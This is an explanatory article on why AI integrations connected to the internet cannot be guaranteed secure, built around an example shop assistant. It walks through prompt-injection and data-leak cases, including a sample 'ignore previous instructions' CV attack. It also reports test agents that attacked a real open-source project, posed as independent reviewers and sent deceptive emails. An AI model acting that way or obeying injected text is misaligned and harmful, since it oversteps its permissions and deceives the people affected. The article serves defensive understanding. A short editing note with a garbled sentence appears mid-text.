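# Why no internet-connected AI system or API service can be guaranteed secure or error-free

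## What an AI integration is and what a guarantee would have to cover

An AI integration is an application that connects an AI model to other software, to stored data or to the internet. Most companies that build one buy access to a model from a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, instead of running the model themselves. Their software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Some integrations only summarise documents, while others work as agents, in which the model chooses and carries out actions through other software over several steps.

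OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) contains a warning typical of those that providers attach to their services: "no Internet or email transmission is ever fully secure or error free". Read literally, the warning covers only the transmission of data between machines. It also combines two different defects, since a message can arrive garbled without anyone having spied on it. A much broader claim is that nobody can guarantee any internet-connected AI system to be secure or free of error. Whether that is true depends on what such a system consists of and what "guarantee" means.

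### One request, step by step

Suppose an online furniture shop sets up an assistant for its support mailbox. The assistant reads emails from shoppers, searches the web, looks up shoppers' records and sends replies. A shopper writes that her new lamp flickers and asks whether the maker has recalled it and whether she can still return it.

The shop's application builds a request from the email, the shop's standing instructions, and a list of available tools that describes the inputs each one takes. It attaches an API key, a secret string that identifies the shop's account to the provider. Anyone who obtains a copy of the key can send requests in the shop's name. The application sends the request over the internet to the provider's servers, which check the key and feed the text to the model.

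The model cannot open the shop's database. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own". Instead, it can output a tool call, a request that the surrounding software run a function. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which each call has an identifier, a tool name and an input. Here the tool is the record look-up and the input is the shopper's email address. The shop's application reads the call, runs the database query and returns the result in a second request, with the identifier attached to match the result to the call. The second request also repeats the earlier messages. By this point, the shop has sent the provider the shopper's order history and her email.

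To check for a recall, the model next outputs a call for a web search. Anthropic runs this tool on its own servers without involving the shop's code, and a single request can set off several searches before the shop receives any response. The search returns pages written by strangers, which join the same running text as the shop's instructions and the shopper's record. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, points out that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. This weakness allows prompt injection, an attack in which the model takes outside text as an instruction.

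The last tool call is to send an email, with the recipient and the text of the reply as its input. The shop's application runs the call, the mail server delivers the message, and the application reports this to the model in a third request. The model then outputs a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. Answering one question about a lamp has taken three requests to the provider, a database query, at least one web search and an outgoing email.

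The integration can fail even without an attacker. Anthropic limits the number of rounds in the search loop on its servers. If the model reaches the limit, the response comes back marked as paused, and the shop's code has to send the conversation again for the work to continue. If the programmer overlooked this case, the shopper would not get an answer.

The part of this path that matters most for any guarantee is between the model's output and the action. For the look-up and the email, the model only produces text describing the action, and the shop's own code then carries it out or blocks it.

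### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

The shop could write the code for each tool by hand, but companies increasingly use connectors, which are ready-made software that links a model to an outside service. Many connectors follow an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Model Context Protocol introduction compares the standard to a USB-C port, which works with many devices. Developers download the project's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

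Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The shop's application would be the host. It creates one client for each server, and each server provides access to one service, such as the order database or the mail system. The host keeps the full conversation and should give each server only the context it needs, so the mail connector cannot read what the database connector returned unless the host passes it on. Since the July 2026 version, each request is also self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's identity. Earlier versions relied on a session that both sides had to maintain.

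The standard itself provides less of this separation than the design might suggest. The project's Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and it classes tools as "arbitrary code execution", meaning software that might do anything its operator likes. But the specification also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so its requirements are not evidence that a given host meets them. The boundaries exist only if the host's developers built them correctly.

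### Breaches, outages and wrong output

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal agencies divides information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and most of the field does the same. Under the Code, confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Availability means timely and reliable access to it. In the shop, confidentiality fails if another shopper receives the lamp buyer's home address, integrity fails if an outsider changes her order, and availability fails if the assistant cannot reach her record while she waits.

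Philosophers have picked at this scheme. *Defining Information Security* raises the case of *Defining Information Security*|

[Correction: the marker just above is malformed. Please delete the paragraph that starts "Philosophers have picked at this scheme" and use the next one in its place.]

Philosophers have questioned this scheme. *Defining Information Security* gives the example of a time-lock, which protects a safe by making its contents unavailable. Security therefore does not always require availability on demand. For the shop, the three words mean little until somebody writes down who should have access to what, and when.

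It helps to sort failures by their effect. In a breach, someone reads or changes data without the right to do so. In an outage, the service does not work when people need it. The third kind is a wrong output or action, which can happen when every server is running and nobody has broken in. For example, the assistant might tell the shopper that her return period has ended when she has two weeks left. Syed and colleagues stress that such errors become much worse once a model can act. A person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. Their examples include an agent that deletes active files because the names matched "old".

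These kinds of failure can share causes. An attacker can cause an outage, and a successful prompt injection causes a wrong action that may lead to a breach.

Whether a wrong answer counts as a security failure depends on the definition. The U.S. Code defines an incident as an event that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. An honest mistake about a return period would normally do neither. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, uses a broader definition. It requires a secure system to behave as intended and avoid unintended behaviour that amounts to a loss, and it recognises that a system can fail the user's expectations even while following its design. Contracts can disclaim both errors and security failures. In one sentence of its *App Developer Terms* (2025),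 which govern apps and connectors that outside developers attach to ChatGPT, OpenAI declines to promise that the feature will be uninterrupted, accurate or error free, or that content will be secure.

### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds for every case within a stated scope, under stated assumptions. A single case within the scope that lacks the property while the assumptions hold is enough to refute the guarantee, but cases outside the scope have no bearing on it.

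The furniture shop could have a rule that the email tool sends replies only to the address on the shopper's order. A programmer can put this check into ordinary code between the model's output and the mail server, so that it applies whatever the model outputs. The scope is every call to the email tool. The assumptions are that the check has no bug, that the address on the order is right and that nothing else can reach the mail server. Even if they all hold and the rule is never broken, the system would not be secure in any broad sense. The shopper's data could still leave the company in the wording of a web search, which uses a different tool, and the right person could still receive a false answer.

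Mathematical proofs have the same structure. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof, caution that a proof covers exactly what someone stated, which may not be what they wanted. A proof's assumptions can also fail to cover what matters. The designers of an older cipher called DFC offered "provable" security in a NIST competition for a new encryption standard. According to *Status Report on the First Round*, the proof covered some forms of attack under a certain mathematical model, and other researchers then applied attacks from outside that model to reduced versions of the cipher. They did this without finding a mistake in the proof.

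Test results differ from a guarantee because a test covers only the cases somebody tried. An email of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>400</sup>, forms. Most are gibberish, but a million test emails would still be a vanishing share of the sensible ones. NIST notes that observation can reveal that a system is insecure, but no observation allows anyone to declare an arbitrary system secure. The exception is a system with few enough possible inputs to test them all, such as a tool that accepts only twelve warehouse codes.

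An audit opinion is an expert's judgement that the evidence supports a claim. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* separates the claim, the evidence and the argument connecting them, and allows that the argument may contain assumptions and judgements. An auditor can get these wrong even when every document is genuine. A certification records that an assessor found a product or organisation to meet a written standard. It covers only the standard's requirements and what the assessor examined.

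Some guarantees are promises to pay. Under the App Developer Terms, the developer agrees to cover OpenAI against third-party claims arising from the app, while OpenAI caps its own total liability at $100. Such clauses determine who bears a loss, but they don't change its probability, except perhaps by giving someone a reason to be careful. Payment also can't make a shopper's leaked address private again.

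### Two versions of the claim

Under this definition, the claim that nobody can guarantee an internet-connected AI system can mean two things. The strong form is that nothing about such a system can be guaranteed. The weak form is that no guarantee covers the whole system against every attacker and every fault. The strong form implies the weak one, but the weak form could be true even if many narrower guarantees hold.

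One sound guarantee would refute the strong form if it covered something people care about. A guarantee that an API key has a fixed number of characters would hardly count. The shop's address rule is a better candidate, but guaranteeing it would require establishing that the checking code is correct and that the assumptions hold in a running system. NIST's point about observation doesn't settle whether anyone can do this, because a proof is a different kind of evidence from a test. The seL4 developers argue that formal verification can show the absence of bugs, while testing shows only their presence.

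Refuting the weak form would take far more. Someone would have to state a property that covers the shop's code, its connectors, the provider's servers and the model's response to any text a stranger might write, and then show that it always holds. The guarantee could not simply assume security, as in "secure provided that no attack succeeds", because that is true of every system and so gives no assurance. A separate guarantee for each part would not be enough either. NIST quotes the engineer John Thomas, who argued in 2013 that safe parts make a system safer, but that a truly safe system also needs those parts to interact safely.

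NIST settles for a lower target, the "adequately secure" system. Such a system meets a minimum tolerable level of security, and improving it further would require disproportionate spending, delay or loss of performance. This is a sensible engineering standard, but it doesn't establish which properties of the system, if any, hold without exception.

Choosing between the two forms requires evidence, and the answer matters in practice to the furniture shop. If the strong form is right, every safeguard the shop buys can only make failures less likely. If only the weak form is right, the shop can rule out some failures entirely, under assumptions it can check, and spend its remaining effort on the others.

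## The attack surface that connections create

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights. The furniture shop's assistant depends on at least eight of them to answer one email about a lamp. Together they make up its attack surface, the points where an attacker can put something in or take something out. Most of these boundaries are older than AI models, since web shops already had passwords, suppliers and log files. The model adds a path between them, because text that arrives at one boundary can trigger an action at another.

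### Keys and access tokens

The shop's server holds the API key for the model and access tokens for the other services the assistant uses. An access token is a string that lets one program act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. Many services issue tokens under the OAuth standard. Anyone with a copy of a token can usually do whatever it permits. A thief could use the API key to run up the shop's bill, or use the token for the order database to read every shopper's record without sending the assistant a message.

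Thieves did this on a large scale in August 2025. Many companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, written for Google by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes how a group used Drift's tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts. The group then searched the stolen data for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud keys. It also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

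The break-in had started months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the company found intruders had got into its GitHub account, where it kept code, between March and June. Salesloft said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the intruders then moved into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there. The company did not explain how they had entered the GitHub account.

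Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of hundreds of victims, reported that the thieves had copied the text of its support cases, which can include secrets that customers paste in when they ask for help. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Says Support Case Data Compromised by Breach of Salesloft’s Drift* reports that Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. The thieves did not get into Cloudflare's services, but the company accepted responsibility for its choice of tools.

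On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and Drift's model played no part in the theft. The attackers used tokens that were working as designed.

A similar theft followed in June 2026 at Klue, a market intelligence firm. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports that an intruder used Klue's integrations to reach customers' sales data in Salesforce and other platforms. The victims included the security companies Huntress and Tanium.

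### The web application

The shop's application is ordinary web software, with a staff login, a database and a mailbox that accepts messages from anyone. An attacker can type anything into its public forms and send it any request. If the code has a flaw, the attacker may take over a staff member's session or run programs on the server, which would expose the shop's records, keys and outgoing mail all at once.

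AI features bring new code of this kind, with ordinary bugs. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which can read web pages and act on them for a user. The firm Manifold Security disclosed the flaw in July 2026. The extension waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but it never checked that the click came from a person. Any other extension in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical for users who had let Claude act without asking.

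This was a demonstration by researchers. The model received what looked like a proper request from its user, so the attack didn't depend on the model misbehaving. Training it to resist hostile text would not have helped, because the missing check belonged in the extension's code.

### Text that strangers write

Anyone can email the shop or publish a web page about flickering lamps. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can reach an assistant with access to email simply by writing to it. If the model takes the message as an instruction, the damage could extend to everything the assistant's tools can read or do.

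The attacker can also choose who sees the text. In a July 2026 demonstration that Willison recounts, a site showed a hostile page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. A shop employee who opened the same address to check it would have found nothing wrong.

Text written by strangers can also reach the assistant from inside the company. The shop's order records contain names and delivery notes that shoppers typed themselves. When the assistant looks up an order, it reads this text from the shop's own database, so a programmer might easily treat it as trusted. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents in outside content.

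### Connectors

A connector usually acts with the rights of whoever set it up. If the shop's manager links the assistant to the company's files under her own account, the assistant can open whatever she can, including supplier contracts irrelevant to shoppers' questions. An attacker could plant text inside the connected service or try to compromise the connector itself. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden instructions planted in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing software projects, could lead a coding agent to sensitive data through the developer's permissions.

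Combining connectors can create a risk that none of them has alone. The shop's database connector might be harmless by itself because it can't send anything out, and so might a mail connector that can't see any orders. An assistant that uses both can read an order and mail it to a stranger. Willison argues that MCP, the connector standard, encourages users to mix tools from different makers, and the makers cannot protect them from the result. Sometimes a single connector creates the same risk. GitHub's official MCP server could read public bug reports, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes, and researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker could leak private code through it by filing a hostile bug report.

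### Third-party code

Much of the code in the shop's application will come from packages that other people wrote. An attacker who controls one of these packages can run code on the shop's server with the server's rights, which may include reading the API key and the order database. The shop's programmers may never have heard of the package, since packages load other packages. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that applications use to call AI models. Willison notes that such an attack reaches projects with unpinned dependencies, which accept a package's newest version automatically.

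The attack on Cline, a coding assistant, combined a tampered package with prompt injection. Cline used a model to sort bug reports, which anyone could file, and the model had permission to run commands. The sorting job held no publishing credentials, which limited what a hostile report could do directly, but it shared stored files with the job that built new releases, which did hold them. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline, which did not act promptly. An anonymous attacker then exploited it and published an altered version of Cline's package. The altered version only installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, but the attacker could have added something far more harmful.

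An AI agent can attempt this kind of attack too. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models on hacking exercises with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent attacked a real open-source project to try to solve the exercise. It proposed malicious code, used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, and sent the maintainers deceptive emails. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

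### The provider and its suppliers

Many customers share the provider's servers, so a fault there can show one customer's data to another. This happened at ChatGPT in March 2023. OpenAI kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store that reduces queries to the main database. A bug in redis-py, the open-source library that connected OpenAI's software to the cache, exposed some users' data to others. Neither an attacker nor the model was involved. According to OpenAI's notice, which Slashdot quotes, people might have seen another active subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and the expiry date and last four digits of their card. OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and notified the affected users.

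Providers' encryption can also fail at this boundary. Some providers return a model's hidden reasoning to the customer in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back in later requests. In August 2026, Willison described research showing that models in the same family shared one encryption key across users. The researchers gave a stronger model's blocks to a weaker model, which they got to write out the hidden reasoning. The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

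The provider also relies on suppliers that its customers don't choose. OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel to collect data on how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel and exported some of this data. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the attacker got in with a phishing text message. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the exported data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, account identifiers, browser details and referring websites. The theft did not expose chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details. OpenAI clarified in December that the theft had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

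OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers. The furniture shop's customer data would have been safe, but the employee who set up the API account could expect convincing fake OpenAI emails. If one had tricked her into giving up the account password, the breach at Mixpanel would have led to a breach of the shop's own account.

### Stored memory and logs

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and most applications keep logs. An attacker who can read these records gets many conversations at once, and one who can write to them may influence later conversations. For example, if a hostile email causes an assistant to store a false note that a certain address belongs to the warehouse, the assistant may act on that note weeks after the email is gone.

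Documents can act as memory in the same way. In July 2026 the researcher Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot for Word alter the document it was helping to write and copy the instructions into it. Anyone who later used that document as a source could pass the instructions on again, even without the original source.

Logs matter most after a break-in, when the company needs to find out what the intruder took. In the Drift theft, the group deleted records of its queries but didn't affect the underlying logs, so victims could still investigate. A break-in would have been harder to investigate with the audit logs of OpenAI's API platform that winter, because they were missing events from some parts of the platform. OpenAI says the gap began in November 2025, when it left out a setting while splitting one service into several. An unrelated fault disrupted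 the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI opened an incident only on 19 February 2026, after a customer noticed the gap.

### How data gets out

The email tool is the most obvious way for data to leave the shop's system, but there are many others. A web search sends the query to another company. A reply can contain a link or an image, and opening the link or loading the image can send data in the web address. Willison calls the possibilities almost limitless because any tool that can make a web request can pass data to an attacker.

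A common protection is a list of approved destinations, but approving a website can mean approving everyone who has an account there. Early in 2026, researchers found that Superhuman AI, an email assistant, could load images from a Google address that also hosted forms. A malicious email could therefore make it submit dozens of private messages to a stranger's form. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, had the same weakness. Its approved list included Anthropic's API, so injected instructions could make it send a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

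Anthropic's chat assistant had a stricter rule. Its page-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, so an injected instruction could not make the tool open a made-up address containing private data. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched, and that a hostile site could use a chain of such links to extract information. His demonstration obtained a user's name, home city and employer, drawing on the assistant's memory of earlier chats. Anthropic had already found the problem internally and has since stopped the tool from following those links.

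Data can also leak without an attacker. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that over 13,000 internal images from more than 300 organisations ended up in public code repositories during AI-assisted reviews.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a model: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate outward. If an agent meets all three, as the furniture shop's assistant does, an attacker can put an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to retrieve private data and send it out.

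Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports a set of weaknesses in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. Zenity Labs published them on 24 September 2026 under the name SalesBleed. Many companies have a public web form that turns sales enquiries into customer records, and Zenity's researchers put hidden instructions into such a form. When an agent later processed the record in its normal work, it followed the instructions, queried account data such as company names and deal sizes, and leaked the results. The researchers never logged in to the company's Salesforce account, and no employee had to click on anything.

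The last boundary to fail was Trusted URLs, a Salesforce control on outgoing data that removes links to unapproved sites from an agent's output. In a demonstration, Zenity bypassed it by sending the data through the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. Zenity told Salesforce in June, and Salesforce closed the bypass on 18 August.

Salesforce had introduced Trusted URLs because of a very similar attack a year earlier. The security firm Noma reported that attack on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing the new control on 8 September (Salesforce Ben). In the 2025 attack, Salesforce's list of approved image sources still included an expired domain, which the researchers registered and used to receive the leaked data (Willison, 2025). OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records another leak through public forms, affecting both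 Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which the two companies have since patched.

These repeats fit Willison's 2025 observation that companies usually respond to a leak by blocking the route the data took. The model can still take strangers' text as instructions, so the next researcher only needs to find another route. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had a leak of this kind in 2025, is a recent example. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways to get data out of it with an email and no click from the victim.

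### Removing one element at a time

The rule implies that removing any one of the three elements should stop the leak. The furniture shop can try each in turn.

Suppose the shop removes the private data, so the assistant can't look up records, sees one email at a time and answers from the public returns policy. Injected text can no longer extract another shopper's address, because the assistant never has it. But the assistant still writes in the shop's name. A hostile web page could make it tell the lamp buyer that the maker has recalled her lamp and that she should enter her card details on a linked site for a refund, in which case she would hand over the data herself. Removing private data from the assistant may also not be enough if it can affect a system that still holds some. In the Cline case, the job that read strangers' reports held no important secrets but could affect another job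 that did.

Untrusted content is harder to remove, because a support assistant exists to read strangers' emails. The shop could turn it into a tool for staff, with no web search and no access to anything a shopper typed, including delivery notes. Outsiders could then no longer steer it with planted text. It could still mistakenly send one shopper's invoice to another, and a dishonest employee could misuse it.

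Willison recommends cutting off outward communication, because this reduces usefulness the least. OpenAI did something similar in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the outbound network requests ChatGPT can make. For the shop, cutting off outward communication would mean turning off web search and having the assistant write drafts for staff to check and send.

Restricting the shop's email tool to sending replies only to addresses on orders would not be enough to protect shoppers' details. An attacker could get their own address on an order by buying a cheap cushion. The tool could then send them other shoppers' details, unless the shop also limited each look-up to the sender's own orders.

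Even if the shop closed every outward channel, some harm would still be possible. OpenAI warns that under Lockdown Mode, injected text can still affect the behaviour or accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. If the shop's assistant can edit orders, a hostile email could make it cancel them or redirect a customer's sofa to the attacker, without any data leaving the company.

In June 2026 Willison relayed reports that hackers had taken over well-known people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to attach a new email address to them. Meta had given the assistant the power to complete an account recovery, so the hackers could do harm by getting it to change a record, without hiding instructions in other content or extracting data.

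The trifecta is therefore a good test for the theft of data through a model, but it doesn't cover damage to records or thefts that bypass the model. The Agentforce leak and the leak through Claude's page-fetching tool both depended on a model following a stranger's text. Perfect resistance to injected text would not have prevented the Drift theft, the Mixpanel theft or ChatGPT's caching bug, because none of them depended on that.

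Criminals stole data from Drift's and Mixpanel's customers, and the caching bug exposed real subscribers' details. The Agentforce and page-fetching leaks were researchers' demonstrations with no known victims. This difference is weak evidence that prompt injection matters less, since a company may never notice a silent leak, and the attack on Cline was real. It is stronger evidence that a shop can't secure its assistant just by choosing a better model.

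### Less time for patching

All of these boundaries depend on software, which nearly always contains flaws that nobody has found yet. Defenders have to fix a flaw before attackers use it, and AI is reducing the time they have.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. It distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it (working out how to turn it into a successful attack), and an attacker needs to do both. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

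The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, so part of the rise may come from increased spending on it. In curl, which is heavily audited networking software, the model found only one minor flaw that earlier tools had missed. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

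A model that is better at exploiting flaws can help attackers even when defenders find the flaw first. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the weakness was, then use it against everyone who has not yet installed the update. If a model can quickly turn a fix into an attack, updating slowly becomes much more dangerous. Epoch AI concludes that if such abilities were widely available, patching would have to be much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

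Attackers can also exploit flaws before defenders know they exist. In September 2026 attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that reports security flaws to the people who can fix them. Muncaster (2026), in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, reports that they used two unknown flaws in Zammad, DIVD's helpdesk software. According to DIVD, they went from hijacking a session to full control of the server in seconds because an AI agent carried out the attack. The logs supported this because the attack scripts contained notes justifying each action, which a human attacker would hardly bother to write.

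The thieves took volunteers' email addresses and possibly other contact details. DIVD had divided its network into segments, which helped its staff stop the thieves from getting further into it. DIVD CSIRT, the organisation's incident response team, filed the case under the title "When, not if...".

The furniture shop runs something close to a helpdesk, and it would have had very little time to react. Intruder's *CVE-2026-102489* (2026), an entry on one of the two flaws, says the flaw was published on 30 September. On 2 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, with a deadline of 5 October for action. A shop that installs updates once a month could miss such a deadline by more than three weeks. Version 7 of Zammad was already safe from this attack, but Zammad's users could not have known they needed it.

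The shop can speed up its own updates, but it has to wait for other companies to fix flaws in their products. Salesforce took from June to 18 August to fully close the Agentforce leak. Microsoft had 144 days' notice of the self-copying instructions in Word, but no fix covered the whole class of attack when Måløy published his findings.

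## Prompt injection and the missing line between instructions and data

A model can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction because of the form in which it receives its input.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The provider's software joins everything in the lamp conversation, from the furniture shop's instructions to the search results, into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until it produces a reply or a tool call.

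*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how special markers called role tags divide the sequence into the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and replies, and the output of tools. Providers train models to give these roles different authority. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat text from a web page as information rather than instructions. But the tags are themselves tokens in the sequence. Their influence comes from training, and nothing else prevents a sentence on a web page from affecting the next tool call.

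Ye and colleagues tested how much the tags affect a model's internal representation of text. They placed identical passages inside different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to detect which tag was present. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on that activity. The researchers then labelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four open models, the probe still gave these messages an average probability of 76–88% of being the user's words, so the way the text sounded affected its representation more than the label did. In a separate test, injected commands succeeded more often when the probe rated them as more user-like.

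The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the roles more clearly. The experiment still gives a plausible mechanism for prompt injection, in which a model treats a command on a web page as if it came from the user because it resembles something a user would write.

### A CV with hidden text

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a widely reported account of the problem. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote it. The NCSC withholds most staff surnames.

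His example is a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate's CV includes hidden text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the application puts all of the CV's text into the same sequence as the recruiter's instruction. If the model treats the hidden text as an instruction, it approves the candidate regardless of their qualifications.

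This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later process. Syed and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating it against several deployed applications. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model, for example by telling a shop's chatbot to disregard the returns policy. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection.

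The difference affects whose access rights the attacker can use. If the shop has properly limited what its chatbot can access, a shopper who manipulates it may only be able to make it do what it can already do for that shopper. The candidate with the hidden text uses the recruiter's access rights. The two kinds overlap in the shop's mailbox assistant, because a shopper's email is both a request the assistant should serve and text from an outsider.

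### How databases keep data from becoming commands

Prompt injection takes its name from an older attack on databases. Most web shops send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. To find a shopper's order by surname, the shop's code might send this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks tell the database where the surname begins and ends. Suppose the code builds each command by pasting in whatever the shopper typed. A shopper called O'Brien then produces this:

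`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname and parses "Brien" as part of the command. The shopper gets only an error, but an attacker could type something after the apostrophe that forms a valid command. This attack, called SQL injection, can let an outsider extract or change a whole database.

A parameterised query prevents it. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder:

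`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The code passes the surname separately from the command. The database interprets the command before it uses the surname, then only compares the surname with those on file. If a shopper types an entire SQL command into the box, the database looks for a customer whose surname matches that text. The programmer doesn't have to predict any attacks. This protection is guaranteed for every value passed through a placeholder, provided the database software handles placeholders correctly.

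The defence against SQL injection protects only the programs that use it. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of SQL injection in the 2010s, when many websites had not adopted protections. David C writes that such attacks are now rare in websites, although Malwarebytes, a security company, points out that they still occur 27 years after the first documented case in 1998.

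A model's API doesn't offer the same protection, even though it has separate fields for the developer's instructions and for tool results, because the provider's software joins those fields into one sequence. A database interprets commands but only compares values, and the placeholder makes it treat the shopper's text as a value. In a model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", and every token goes through the same calculation.

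The assistant's work also differs from the database's. No shop needs to run a surname as a command, so the database can safely treat every surname as data. But the lamp buyer's email may ask the shop to send a replacement to her office, and the assistant is supposed to act on that. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, gives the example of an agent that learns to use an API from a web page, which requires it to follow instructions it finds in data. Banning this entirely would block much of what people want agents to do. Some part of the system therefore has to decide which instructions to follow, and in many integrations that part is the model.

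### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a different kind of flaw, called a confused deputy, in which an attacker with few rights gets a program to use its greater rights on the attacker's behalf. For example, the furniture shop might have a program that can open every invoice and sends a copy to anyone who enters an order number. If a shopper enters someone else's number, the program checks its own permission to open the file, rather than the shopper's, and sends the shopper a stranger's invoice.

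The shop can fix this by making the program check the shopper's rights instead of its own. The check is ordinary code and applies to every request.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no place for such a check. The recruiter's model acts with the recruiter's authority, but its decision comes from one calculation over the recruiter's and the candidate's words together. Software outside the model can inspect the result, as when the shop's code blocks an email to an address that isn't on the order. But if the assistant outputs a call to cancel an order, the call looks the same whether the shopper's request or a stranger's hidden sentence caused it.

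### The NCSC's argument

The argument that prompt injection will remain has three premises:

1. Current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.
2. Training models to prioritise instructions, marking the data and scanning for attacks only change the probability that an injection works.
3. Attackers can rephrase an injection without limit.

David C concludes that developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks but cannot remove the risk. At one point he says the risk "can't be mitigated", but the evidence better supports his weaker claim elsewhere that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever mitigate it as fully as SQL injection.

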